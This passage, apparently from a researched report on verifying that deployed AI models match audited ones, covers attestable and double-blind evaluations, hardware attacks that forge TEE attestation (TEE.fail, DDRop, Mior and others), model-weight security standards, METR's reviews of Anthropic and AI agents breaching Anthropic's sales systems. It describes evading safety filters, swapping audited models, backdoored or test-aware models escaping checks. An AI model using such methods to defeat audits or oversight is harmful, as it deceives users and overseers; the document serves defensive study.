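The filter itself was much less reliable, missing 46% of the unsafe content in ToxicChat. If the tutor's model gave dangerous answers to 2% of requests and the filter missed 46% of those answers, students would still receive dangerous answers to about 0.9% of requests, with a valid proof attached. A dishonest developer can also study the public filter and find ways around it. Jin and colleagues therefore warn that their proof "should not be interpreted or advertised as proof-of-safety".

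Their setup has another gap. The agent used GPT-5.1 and the filter used Llama Guard 3, both through outside companies' APIs. The hardware's signature can show that the program sent its text to the right address, but not which model answered. Running the filter's model inside the TEE would close this gap for the filter, but not for the agent.

### Clean rooms, and the first real audits

A clean-room evaluation hides the developer's weights from the auditor and the auditor's questions from the developer. Auditors have good reason to keep their questions hidden. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in the training of about half of 31 models.

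In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe a 2024 rehearsal by the nonprofit OpenMined and staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. They used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of Anthropic's models, and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of the institute's secret questions. The process took 28 minutes. Transferring the files and running the test took 71 seconds, and the participants spent the rest preparing and approving the computation. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that nothing the rehearsal protected was actually confidential.

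On August 27, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced a test of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on an NVIDIA H100 in Google's cloud. One auditor, the nonprofit AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), used unpublished questions from the industry group MLCommons about weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other dangers. The other, Singapore's AI Safety Institute, used its own questions about content that is harmful in Singapore.

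Each side submitted its code to the enclave, which would run nothing until both sides had approved it. The method lets either side redact secret passages, and a program then checks that the redacted code calls only functions on an approved list, none of which can send data out. But Gemini's code relied on Google's proprietary functions, and replacing them would have taken too much work, so AVERI agreed to go ahead without being able to inspect everything. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system and get the same hash, because each build includes a private signing key. Google's own service checked and signed the hardware's report.

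Google owned the model, ran the cloud and helped verify the enclave, so AVERI was relying heavily on the company it was hiding its questions from. This arrangement still protected the questions better than sending them to Google's API in readable form. But Trask and colleagues report no scores, and the enclave shut down after the test, so nothing connected the tested weights to the ones deployed to Gemini's users. AVERI's staff also graded the answers, and a hardware signature can't cover human grading, so a public log would need the graders' signatures too.

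The pilot used real secrets but left out the last part of the Attestable Audits protocol, in which the service proves that it runs the audited weights. The Cambridge prototype included that proof but used a small public model. No published audit seems to have combined the proof with real secrets.

Other clean-room work gives auditors access to a model's internals, which Tlaie and Farrell (2025) advocate in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (2026), by McCann-Sayles and Verma, describes a trial by Pour Demain, a policy group in Brussels. The trial used software from McCann-Sayles and Verma's company, Tinfoil, which sells confidential computing, to run GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion weights, on eight H200 GPUs. Confidential computing slowed the model by about 7% in ordinary use and 33% when the auditor's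 tool was copying out its internal values. The tool forces the CPU to submit work to the GPU in many small pieces, the same bottleneck that Asad and Grunseid found. The trial suggests that size is no longer the main obstacle to running large models entirely inside TEEs, which *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) calls impractical.

### Proof of identity and proof of safety

Phala, a company that offers AI models in attested TEEs, lists a version of Google's Gemma 4 with most of its refusals removed. It refuses 11 of 100 test requests, while the original refused all 100. Customers can verify that they are getting this model just as well as they could verify a safe one.

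The hardware would sign a result of 0% harmful answers even if the audit code never asked the model a question. When the dataset is secret, users can't check the questions themselves, so they depend on the auditor and the regulator to have chosen good ones. Good questions can still miss problems, and MLCommons warns that a good score on its benchmark means only that the test has "not identified critical safety weaknesses". Comparing hashes also can't expose a model that behaves better when it recognizes a test, or one that someone gave a backdoor before the audit, because in both cases the hash is the same during the test and afterward.

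These objections are correct, and an official-looking signature may lead people to trust a weak test more than they should. Attestation is still useful because it ties the score to a specific system. Suppose the audit reports a harmful-answer rate of 0.1%, but the tutor's developer sends the service 1,000 dangerous questions and gets 20 harmful answers instead of the expected one. Without attestation, the developer couldn't tell whether the provider had swapped the model, someone had edited the prompt, or the audit's questions had been too easy. If signatures show that all 20 answers came from the audited system, with the same prompt and settings, the developer can rule out the first two explanations and ask the auditor to add harder questions.

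### Repeating the audit after every update

Any change to the weights produces a new hash, so each new version starts without a score and audits can easily fall behind releases. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite Model Card* (2025) dates from July 2025, 13 months before the company announced the double-blind test of that model. By then Google had released results for a successor in its *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Model Evaluation* (2026).

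A test score from one version of a model can be a poor guide to the next. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) tested how often Gemini models followed medical guidance in 3,200 scenarios. Across five versions of Gemini Flash, from 3 to 3.8, the share of answers that fully followed the guidance rose from 74.8% to 83.1%. These changes were all improvements, but nobody could have known that without testing each new version, and the same updates might have made the models worse at something else.

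Computing is a minor expense in these audits, but they can take up a lot of people's time. If a provider changed its system twice a week and each change required an audit with 28 minutes of meetings, as in the 2024 rehearsal, the participants would spend about 49 hours a year in meetings. That doesn't include legal agreements and detailed code review, which Trask and colleagues name among the main bottlenecks. *Auditor in a box* separates technical problems from problems of process, such as how two parties agree on what the enclave should do and what happens when it goes wrong.

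The parties could avoid most of this work by approving the software image, audit code and dataset once. The audit could then run automatically on each new version, and the serving TEE would refuse any version without a log entry. On a GPU, the audit would delay an urgent fix by minutes, and the parties would not need to meet first.

Automatic audits would also make it easy for a provider to test many versions and publish only the best score. Trask and colleagues cite a leading lab that tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of models, and published the top scorer. Attestable Audits offers some protection. The TEE publishes a signed statement each time an audit starts, so outsiders could notice a missing result. But the TEE publishes this statement before it receives the weights, so outsiders couldn't tell which model the missing result belonged to. The TEE could fix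 this by logging the hash of the weights before it runs the first test question.

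## Attacks that break or forge attestation

The chemistry tutor's developer can rely on a signed record only if nobody can make the hardware sign a false one. Several research teams did this in 2025 and 2026, some by putting a small circuit board between a server's processor and its memory, and others by controlling only the host's software. Other attacks leave the hardware alone and redirect the customer's connection to a different machine.

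### Freshness, and why large encrypted memories lack it

The encryption in confidential computing keeps a server's memory secret but doesn't guarantee that the processor reads back the latest value it wrote, a property called freshness. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, compare such memory to a locked notebook whose pages have no numbers or dates. For example, a program might store "debugging allowed" in memory and later overwrite it with "debugging forbidden". If an attacker restores the old encrypted block, it decrypts correctly, and the processor acts on "debugging allowed".

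A processor can ensure freshness by keeping a counter for each block of memory, raising it with every write, and storing a check value that depends on the counter. An attacker could restore the old counter along with the old data, so the counters need their own counters, forming a tree that continues until the last counter fits on the chip. If each 64-byte entry in the tree covers eight blocks or entries below it, 512 megabytes of memory need eight levels and a terabyte needs twelve. The tree takes about a seventh as much space as the data. The processor can keep the top levels on the chip, but reading a rarely used block would still take several extra reads.

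Intel accepted such overhead in the first version of SGX, which protected single programs on personal computers, but dropped the protection that caused it in the server versions. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) traces this to a change in the encryption that raised the limit on protected memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte.

The newer encryption is also deterministic, so the same data at the same address always looks the same when encrypted. Someone who can watch the memory can therefore recognize a repeated value without decrypting it.

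### Three attacks that need physical access

An interposer is a circuit board that fits between a memory module and its socket. Researchers have used interposers to attack Intel SGX, as well as Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, which protect whole virtual machines. All three attacks below also assume that the attacker controls the server's software.

| Attack | Cost of equipment | Memory | Most serious results |
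|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | Under $50 | DDR4 | Reading and changing SGX memory; false SEV-SNP attestation |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Under $1,000 | DDR5 | Theft of an Intel attestation key |
| DDRop (2026) | $159 | DDR5 | Reading a TDX machine's memory; a forged TDX measurement |

**Battering RAM**, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, uses a board that makes two addresses lead to the same place in memory. The attacker can then use one address to copy or replace encrypted data that the processor protects at the other (Keysight, 2025). Wilke's dissertation describes an earlier attack of this kind that forged SEV-SNP attestation reports. Intel and AMD processors check for duplicate addresses when the server starts, but Battering RAM creates them afterward (The Hacker News, 2025).

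TEE.fail only records the traffic between processor and memory. Earlier work estimated that such a setup would cost about $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs from second-hand equipment using tweezers and a soldering iron.

The researchers used it to watch the Intel program that certifies each machine's attestation keys. To make a signature, that program writes a table of intermediate results to memory, then looks up one entry for every few bits of a secret number. Equal values look equal when encrypted, so the researchers could tell which entries the program had looked up. From a single signature, they recovered the secret number and used it to calculate the machine's key. With the key, they could sign any SGX or TDX report on any computer, with no protection running. The machine they attacked had Intel's "UpToDate" status, so a customer who insisted on the latest updates would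 still have accepted the false reports.

On AMD's Zen 5 processors, the team extracted signing keys from a program inside a confidential virtual machine. AMD's newest protection hides encrypted memory from the hypervisor, but it didn't stop the attack because an interposer doesn't go through the hypervisor. The result is less general than the Intel one, since a program's own key can't sign AMD's attestation reports.

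**DDRop** changes what the processor reads. The board causes an error in a write command and then blocks the memory module's error signal. The module discards the write, but the processor continues as though the write had succeeded. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that, according to the researchers, this is the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system, whereas earlier attacks only read data.

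On TDX, only Intel's firmware may edit the page tables that control access to protected memory. The firmware fills each new table with empty entries. De Meulemeester and colleagues dropped those writes, so the table kept older contents they had prepared, which decrypted into entries of their choosing. A virtual machine under their control could then reach any address in the server's memory.

To read another customer's virtual machine, the attackers overwrote the setting that forbids debugging. They didn't have that machine's key, so whatever they wrote decrypted to random bits, and each attempt had a 50% chance of switching debugging on. At least one of five attempts would succeed about 97% of the time, if failed attempts do no damage. The host could then copy the machine's memory in readable form and restore the original setting. The victim's attestation status did not change.

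The researchers also forged attestation, which matters more for safety evaluations. They started their own virtual machine and overwrote its launch measurement with that of a legitimate machine. Because their machine's records used their own key, they could write the exact value they wanted, and Intel's firmware signed it. A provider could use the same method to run an untested model while presenting the audited program's measurement. The false program could also report the audited model's hash, 7c1e in the earlier example, whatever weights it had loaded. DDRop can interfere with protected virtual machines on AMD, but the researchers forged attestation only on TDX.

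The chip makers have not offered fixes for the 2025 attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigation for TEE.fail, and its *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* says the same about duplicate-address attacks reported by a group that overlaps with the Battering RAM team. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and Xeon 6 as affected, and repeats that such attacks are out of scope. Chuang and colleagues report that, according to Intel, no microcode update can change the encryption hardware in current processors.

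For Battering RAM, Intel (2025) recommends cryptographic integrity, an optional mode that attaches a check value to data in memory. It is available on fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors, which are newer than the DDR4 servers that Battering RAM targets. The mode blocks DDRop's debugging attack on another customer's machine but not its forged measurement. Because DDRop exploits the missing freshness, a complete fix would need new hardware, though firmware updates might make particular uses of the flaw harder.

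### What happened to GPU attestation

None of these teams extracted a key from a GPU. An interposer board fits between a processor and a plug-in memory module, but a data-center GPU's memory is in the same package as the GPU, so there is no socket for the board.

A customer relies on the CPU's attestation to know that the GPU is attached to the protected machine. Chuang and colleagues exploited this by presenting a forged TDX report together with a genuine NVIDIA attestation from a GPU in another computer. The customer's check passed, although the work ran without any protection. The applications they attacked this way included a language model front end built with Phala's dstack toolkit.

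A forged CPU measurement can cause the same problem without a borrowed GPU. An attacker who replaces the program that checks the GPU and loads its weights can substitute different weights on a genuine GPU with genuine firmware. The GPU's signature would be valid, but it would cover only the firmware.

### Attacks from the host's software alone

AMD designed SEV-SNP to protect a virtual machine from a malicious hypervisor, so a successful attack by the hypervisor contradicts AMD's claims. Researchers, mostly from ETH Zurich, published several such attacks between October 2025 and November 2026.

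SEV-SNP relies on a security co-processor inside the CPU. When the server starts, the co-processor fills in a table that records who owns each page of memory and what they may do with it. It also signs the attestation reports. The co-processor, the main cores and the memory communicate over AMD's Infinity Fabric, a network inside the CPU. According to the ETH Zurich team's *Overview of Interconnect Corruption Attacks (XCA)*, the attacks are possible because Infinity Fabric was designed for performance and lets software on the host change some of its settings, so it doesn't provide the security that SEV-SNP needs.

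*Mior* (2026) uses such a setting to send the co-processor's writes to a device the attacker controls instead of to memory. The team chose a graphics card as the device because the co-processor appears to read its values back to check them, and the card could return them (The Hacker News, *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets*, 2026). The server then started without errors, but part of the real table was still empty, including the entry that protects the table itself. The hypervisor could then rewrite the protections, switch a confidential virtual machine into debugging mode, and read and change its memory. This worked in all 1,000 attempts. In a second test, the team copied a harmless machine's measurement into a malicious one, and the co-processor signed it.

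*Fabricked* (2026) had also misrouted the co-processor's writes, with the same results. *BreakFAST* (2026) redirects the writes to switch off a protection against devices, and takes 1 to 25 milliseconds. Without changing the routing, *Staleus* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) makes the co-processor ignore newer data in the main cores' caches, so it works from old values in memory. This is again a failure of freshness, but the attack needs no interposer and, unlike Mior, no control of the BIOS, the firmware that starts the server.

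Two other attacks compromise virtual machines without forging reports. StackWarp changes the course of a program inside a running virtual machine (The Hacker News, 2026). *SKYFALL* lets a hypervisor recover data that a protected machine has left in the processor's cache, and its researchers used it to obtain a disk-encryption key from a test machine.

| Attack | What the attacker controls | Processors | AMD's response |
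|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricked | Hypervisor and BIOS | EPYC 7003 to 9005 | Firmware, November and December 2025 |
| StackWarp | Host software | Zen 1 to Zen 5 | Microcode, July and October 2025 |
| Staleus | Hypervisor | Zen 4 and Zen 5 | Accepted as in scope; advisory |
| Mior | Hypervisor, BIOS and a device | Zen 5; possibly Zen 3 and Zen 4 | Firmware dated August 2026; platform firmware planned for December |
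| Skyfall | Hypervisor | EPYC | Microcode dated August 2026; platform firmware planned for November |

AMD patches these attacks, unlike the interposers, but the patches take time to arrive. AMD gives platform firmware to server makers, who turn it into BIOS updates for their customers. For Mior, AMD planned to give server makers the firmware in December 2026, weeks after the researchers published the attack.

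The fixes have also been narrow. *RMPocalypse* (2025) had already attacked the same ownership table on every AMD processor that supports SEV-SNP, and the Mior team found that the flaw it had discovered was unrelated to the one AMD fixed after Fabricked. Overlapping groups of researchers at ETH Zurich found most of these flaws, which have several causes, so further searching will probably turn up more.

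Staleus does not apply to Intel TDX, which has no such co-processor, but host software can still attack TDX. *Confidential Computing's Inconvenient Truth* (Unmitigated Risk blog, 2026) lists TDXRay, which reconstructs users' prompts word for word by watching how a language model's software uses the processor's cache. TDXRay reads data without altering the model or forging a report, so the tutor's developer would still get the tested system. But it could be a serious leak for an auditor who runs secret test questions in a TEE.

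### Verifying one machine and talking to another

A customer's software usually connects to a server through TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. Attested TLS adds an attestation report, so the customer can check the server's software while setting up the connection. The report has to be tied to that connection, or the customer might check a genuine machine and send the question to a different one.

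SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden that found this problem in practice. The researchers tested seven ways of tying a report to a connection, and none prevented an attacker from relaying a genuine machine's report while receiving the customer's data on a compromised machine. The flaw is in the protocol, so it isn't specific to one company's chips. Affected products include Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp and Edgeless Systems' Contrast. The vulnerability, CVE-2026-33697, is rated high severity.

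Individual products can change how they set up connections, but a general fix depends on better standards. A working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets internet standards, is developing a replacement using formal verification, meaning mathematical proofs about a protocol.

Encrypting each question with a key from the attested report, as in the white paper's design, should resist simple relaying. Signing each answer inside the TEE also helps, because another machine couldn't produce the right signature. Neither measure helps if the attacker has compromised, perhaps with DDRop, a machine that itself passes attestation. The customer would then be talking to the machine it had checked, but the check would have wrongly passed a compromised machine.

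### Why chip makers exclude physical attacks

Intel has said since 2021, well before these attacks, that its server encryption gives limited secrecy, and no integrity or replay protection, against someone with physical access. These limits follow from the decision to protect a terabyte of memory at an acceptable speed. Chip makers also expect data centers to have locks, guards and cameras. A cloud company has little to gain from attacking its own customers' machines, and *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) argues that the damage to the company's reputation and future revenue would far outweigh any benefit.

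This is a reasonable position for a bank that rents servers from a large cloud company. The bank mainly wants protection from hackers and the cloud's remote administrators, and it can require physical security in its contract. But confidential computing is often described as protecting against more than that. KU Leuven says the technology is designed to shield data "even from the cloud provider itself". Apart from flaws like Mior, current hardware does shield data from the provider's software and remote staff, but not from a technician who can open the server.

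The exclusion of physical attacks matters much more for a safety evaluation when the company making the claim also owns the data center. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) explains that a TEE separates who runs a chip, who secures it, and whose data it processes. The attestation is credible because of that separation. A cloud company that rents servers to an unrelated model provider has little reason to help the provider swap the tested model for a cheaper one. But a provider that runs the model in its own data center has both a motive to swap it and unlimited physical access to the hardware.

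The cost of the equipment wouldn't deter such a provider. TEE.fail is particularly convenient because one stolen key can sign false reports for any number of servers, so the provider would need to open only one machine. The risk of exposure might deter it, since several employees would have to know and any of them could reveal the secret. A small hosting company could keep the secret more easily. Chuang and colleagues also point to blockchain services that let anyone, anywhere, add a server if it passes attestation, so the operator may be a stranger with a server at home.

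An honest provider's servers are also vulnerable. De Meulemeester and colleagues note that a rogue technician or contractor could install an interposer, someone could hide one in a server during shipping, or authorities could compel access. DDRop requires one brief visit, and the attacker can do the rest through software.

Chip makers sometimes fix flaws outside their threat models. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes a flaw that required physical access and fell outside the company's threat model. AMD released updates anyway, as an extra layer of defense. It can do this when the weakness is in firmware, but a firmware update can't add the freshness that the memory hardware lacks.

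### Making forged evidence harder to use

An ordinary attestation report identifies a genuine chip and its software but not the building the chip is in. Rezabek and colleagues add a second signature from a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component that records hashes of the software a machine starts. The cloud company certifies that the TPM belongs to one of its machines. Some of the TPM's measurements should match those in the Intel chip's report, so the customer compares them to confirm that both came from the same physical server. This prevents an operator from pairing a valid report from one machine with evidence of another machine's location.

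The researchers built a version on Google Cloud servers with Intel TDX. The method doesn't yet work with AMD SEV-SNP, which measures a virtual machine only at launch. The method also requires trusting the cloud company. That is an improvement for a provider that rents its servers, but it adds little if the company certifying the location is the one whose model is under test.

A stricter approach is to accept only particular processors. Intel notes that owners can prove which machines they control by identifying the machines' certificates, and Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain services are adopting either location checks or lists of approved processors. An outside inspector could visit a data center, record its processors and publish the list. The provider could still tamper with a listed machine after the visit, so the approach depends on continuing site security, such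 as seals, cameras and controlled access.

**Updates and revocation.** When AMD fixes a flaw in SEV-SNP, customers can often confirm that a server has the fix because the attestation report includes a firmware version. For the Fabricked fix, for example, AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* lists a minimum version of 28 (0x1C) for EPYC 9004 processors. The tutor's software should refuse anything lower, but someone has to keep that minimum up to date. Unmitigated Risk reports that in 2022 some vulnerable Intel machines still counted as trusted months after researchers disclosed their flaws.

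Version checks don't stop TEE.fail, because the stolen key belonged to an up-to-date machine. Intel could revoke that machine's certificate if it learned of the theft. One possible warning sign is a large service whose reports all trace back to the same few processors. A single customer might not notice this, but many customers could if they published the certificates they received. A provider that stole more keys would be harder to catch.

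**Freshness in hardware.** Chuang and colleagues call for research into encryption that protects large memories without giving up replay protection. A chip maker might not need to extend replay protection to the whole terabyte of memory. Page tables, debugging settings and launch measurements take up little space, and protecting only those would block the DDRop attacks on TDX described above. This partial protection would not stop an attacker from restoring old data elsewhere in memory, or from recognizing repeated values as in TEE.fail. Customers would also have to wait for new processors and for operators to replace their servers, which they keep for years.

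A measurement taken at launch does not change if someone corrupts the program later. *EXIA*, by Huang, Kao and colleagues, proposes also measuring every input to the protected program, so that the user can compare the record with what they meant to send. In tests on two small image-recognition models, this slowed inference by between 0.5% and 18%. The user has to know all the inputs, which would be difficult on a server that handles many customers' questions together. The method also assumes that the processor works correctly, so it is aimed at software flaws rather than attacks like StackWarp or DDRop.

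**Several roots of trust.** A customer can require evidence from two companies' hardware, as Apple does for parts of Private Cloud Compute. If an attacker had a 2% chance of defeating each one, and the chances were independent, the chance of defeating both would be 0.04%. But independence is doubtful when the attacker has physical possession of the server. Intel's and AMD's server processors both lack freshness, and the same technician can also reach a TPM in the same machine. Two roots of trust therefore protect much better against a stolen signing key or a flaw in one company's firmware than against the building's owner. Evidence about the building has to come from someone the owner doesn't control.

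## Security levels, company commitments and law on model weights

An attacker can forge attestation after brief physical access to a server, or with a stolen signing key. How hard either is to get depends on the security of the company that runs the model. Most published standards for that security aim to stop people from stealing a model's weights and do less to stop anyone from altering them.

### RAND's five security levels

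The best-known standard is *Securing AI Model Weights*, which the research organization RAND (2024) published after interviewing 32 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry. It lists 38 ways to steal weights, from cracking passwords to a military takeover, and scores how feasible each one is for five classes of attacker. Each class has a matching security level (SL), which is the protection a system needs to stop most attackers in that class.

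| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor authentication, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders, such as disgruntled employees | Approval by several people for sensitive access, two independent layers of security |
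| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, confidential computing, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

Each level includes everything in the levels below it. SL2 does not cover threats from insiders, so a company that goes no further than SL2 has no planned defense against an employee like the one who edited Grok's prompt in May 2025.

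Confidential computing first appears at SL4, qualified by "when available". The experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was the next strategic step for protecting weights, but RAND judged in mid-2024 that it was not ready for production. That judgment is now out of date, since Apple runs Private Cloud Compute this way. A separate RAND guide to confidential computing repeats a security vendor's description of hardware enclaves as "tamper-proof against physical access", which the interposer attacks disproved.

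### How far protection against theft prevents tampering

RAND limited its study to the theft, copying and mimicry of weights. It acknowledges that integrity matters but leaves it for others to study. Many of its measures also help protect integrity. An intruder will find it harder to copy or change the weights if fewer people can reach them and a second person must approve each sensitive action.

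At SL3, RAND recommends frequent integrity checks, in which the operator compares a system with a "gold image", a record of its approved configuration. These checks should catch altered inference software or a changed startup setting, but would probably miss Eclypsium's attack, which changed only the copy of the weights in memory.

Other measures work only against theft, because they depend on the size of the model. RAND notes that a frontier model takes up terabytes, which makes unauthorized copying easier to notice or prevent. Suppose a group of servers holds a one-terabyte model and sends out 10,000 tokens of answers per second, or about 40 kilobytes. If the hardware limits outgoing data to that rate, a thief using the entire connection would need about 290 days to copy the model.

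Tampering requires far less data, and the data is incoming, so a limit on outgoing traffic wouldn't affect it. The single-fact edit to GPT-J described earlier consists of 20,480 numbers, which take up about 41 kilobytes in a 16-bit format. An attacker could send that in about a second over a connection of the same speed.

RAND also excludes models that anyone can download, reasoning that securing particular copies of a public model has no value. That is correct for theft but not for tampering, because users still depend on the host's copy being unaltered.

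### Drafts for the fifth level

In 2024 RAND wrote that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that works with security staff from AI companies, is trying to make it possible by 2028 or 2029. In March it published the first draft of its standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). The draft assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 people, years to work and up to $1 billion to spend.

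The draft's goals include integrity as well as confidentiality. Chips that handle the weights may run only code that the company has tested and signed, and two people must authorize critical operations on the most sensitive models. Staff must also screen outside data for material that could poison a model. According to the draft, nobody can yet do this reliably against a sophisticated attacker.

In their draft, Thiergart and colleagues also write that the memory protection on NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs depends on a trusted execution environment in the CPU, so the GPU can't protect itself if that environment fails. They add that an attacker might leak data by combining several individually approved operations. New hardware features take years to develop, so they urge AI companies to approach chip makers while the designs can still be changed.

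The draft does little for the tutor, however, because its protected network is only for developing, training and using models internally. The network has no connection to the outside world, so a model that answers questions over the internet has to run elsewhere. Giving priority to internal use is reasonable, since the task force expects much of a frontier model's value to come from automated research inside the company. RAND also exempts weights in production use from complete isolation, and recommends developing hardware modules that could hold the weights and expose only a narrow interface.

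A company could therefore test a model inside a network that is almost impossible to breach and serve customers from a much less secure one. The copy used to serve customers would need a hash check when it leaves the protected network and some protection afterward.

### What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind commit to

The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set out most clearly which attackers the company was trying to stop. Its ASL-3 security standard, which Anthropic first applied to Claude Opus 4 that month, was meant to protect against criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, most employees and state programs that use broad, untargeted techniques. It excluded state programs that target Anthropic specifically and what the company called "sophisticated insiders". Anthropic's measures included limits on outgoing traffic from the systems that hold the weights,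 similar to those RAND recommends at SL4.

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy to separate what it would do on its own from what it thought the whole industry should do. It cited RAND's judgment about SL5 to explain why some of the strictest measures needed collective action. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists further changes to the policy, including new rules on redaction and outside review.

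Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's levels directly. The September 2025 version recommends security at about SL2 for models that could substantially help people carry out cyberattacks or make weapons of mass destruction. It recommends SL3 for models that could greatly accelerate AI research and SL4 for those that could automate it. A model at SL2 has no protection designed to stop insiders or capable states. DeepMind presents these levels as recommendations for the whole field, which is weaker than promising to meet them.

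The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework describes types of controls more than types of attackers. A model that reaches the framework's "High" capability level needs layered defenses, restricted access and regular outside audits. OpenAI says it will stop developing any model that reaches the "Critical" level until it has worked out what security would be sufficient.

All three frameworks are mainly concerned with stolen weights. Outsiders can read the promises but have few ways to check them. Companies can show customers contracts and security certificates, which the Confidential Computing Consortium calls governance assurances, as opposed to cryptographic guarantees. A certificate shows that an auditor found suitable procedures on a certain date, but not which weights a server has loaded.

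Practice may also lag behind policy. In the talk *Security*, the lead author of the SL5 draft said that weights were sometimes still stored on researchers' laptops, though she expected companies to confine them to data centers over time. Even at SL2, RAND recommends that companies keep weights only on servers.

### What an outside reviewer could check

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and their risks, has seen more of Anthropic's evidence than most outsiders. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the company's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against people's intentions. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected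 a higher risk.

The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. It included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, which led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. They could test the report's reasoning and look for omissions, but had no way to inspect Anthropic's servers. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and its feedback led to only minor changes.

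The risk report contains little on tampering that a reviewer could use. In the public version's chapter on misalignment, the subsection on the security of model weights is less than a page long. The chapter also has less than a page on the claim that there is little risk from "deliberately engineered misalignment", the heading that comes closest to covering someone giving a model a harmful behavior on purpose.

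Anthropic then expanded METR's access, announcing on October 15 that six METR staff were getting company computers, desks and nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk team. The Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) says Anthropic can't veto what the six publish about risk but can remove confidential details. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could freely share its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it made the redactions to avoid helping its competitors.

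METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July had been low, but said the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. The embedded staff were therefore willing to disagree with their host in public. Both November documents are about AI's effect on research, so the tutor's developer can't learn from them which model the API serves. A team with this much access could probably investigate that if Anthropic agreed.

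Other companies have given METR access for shorter periods. Google, Meta and OpenAI joined Anthropic in the pilot that produced METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which looked at the risk from AI agents that the companies use internally.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that none of this amounts to real oversight, because METR has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw their access at any time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. Gyges is right that the comparison is weak, because a bank can't remove its supervisor. However, METR discloses its ties and the terms of its access, so readers can at least take them into account.

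Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies rarely make standardized safety claims that anyone could cleanly verify or refute. Nobody yet knows how to write such a claim about loss of control over AI, Cotra's main subject. It is much easier to write one about whether a server holds the same weights that an evaluator tested. The company could publish a hash of the weights, and the result of the check would not depend much on the reviewer's judgment or friendships.

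### The Cathedral intrusion

In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral used AI agents to test Anthropic's defenses under a program in which Anthropic invites outsiders to look for flaws. Former staff of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency founded Cathedral, which sells security tools to government and business. 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Washington Post, gives Anthropic's account that Cathedral first spent several days attacking Anthropic's own software without success. It then turned to commercial software from other suppliers, which Anthropic used for sales and administration. Cathedral says its agents found a way in there in less than 12 hours.

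*AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the agents reached meeting transcripts, salary details and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models. Anthropic confirmed that they had entered a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, but said they never reached source code, model weights or customers' conversations with Claude. It also said that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. According to *Agentes de IA de una 'startup' acceden a Anthropic* (Europa Press, 2026), the company also said that it had no evidence of anyone else using the flaws and that Cathedral had exaggerated what they meant for national security.

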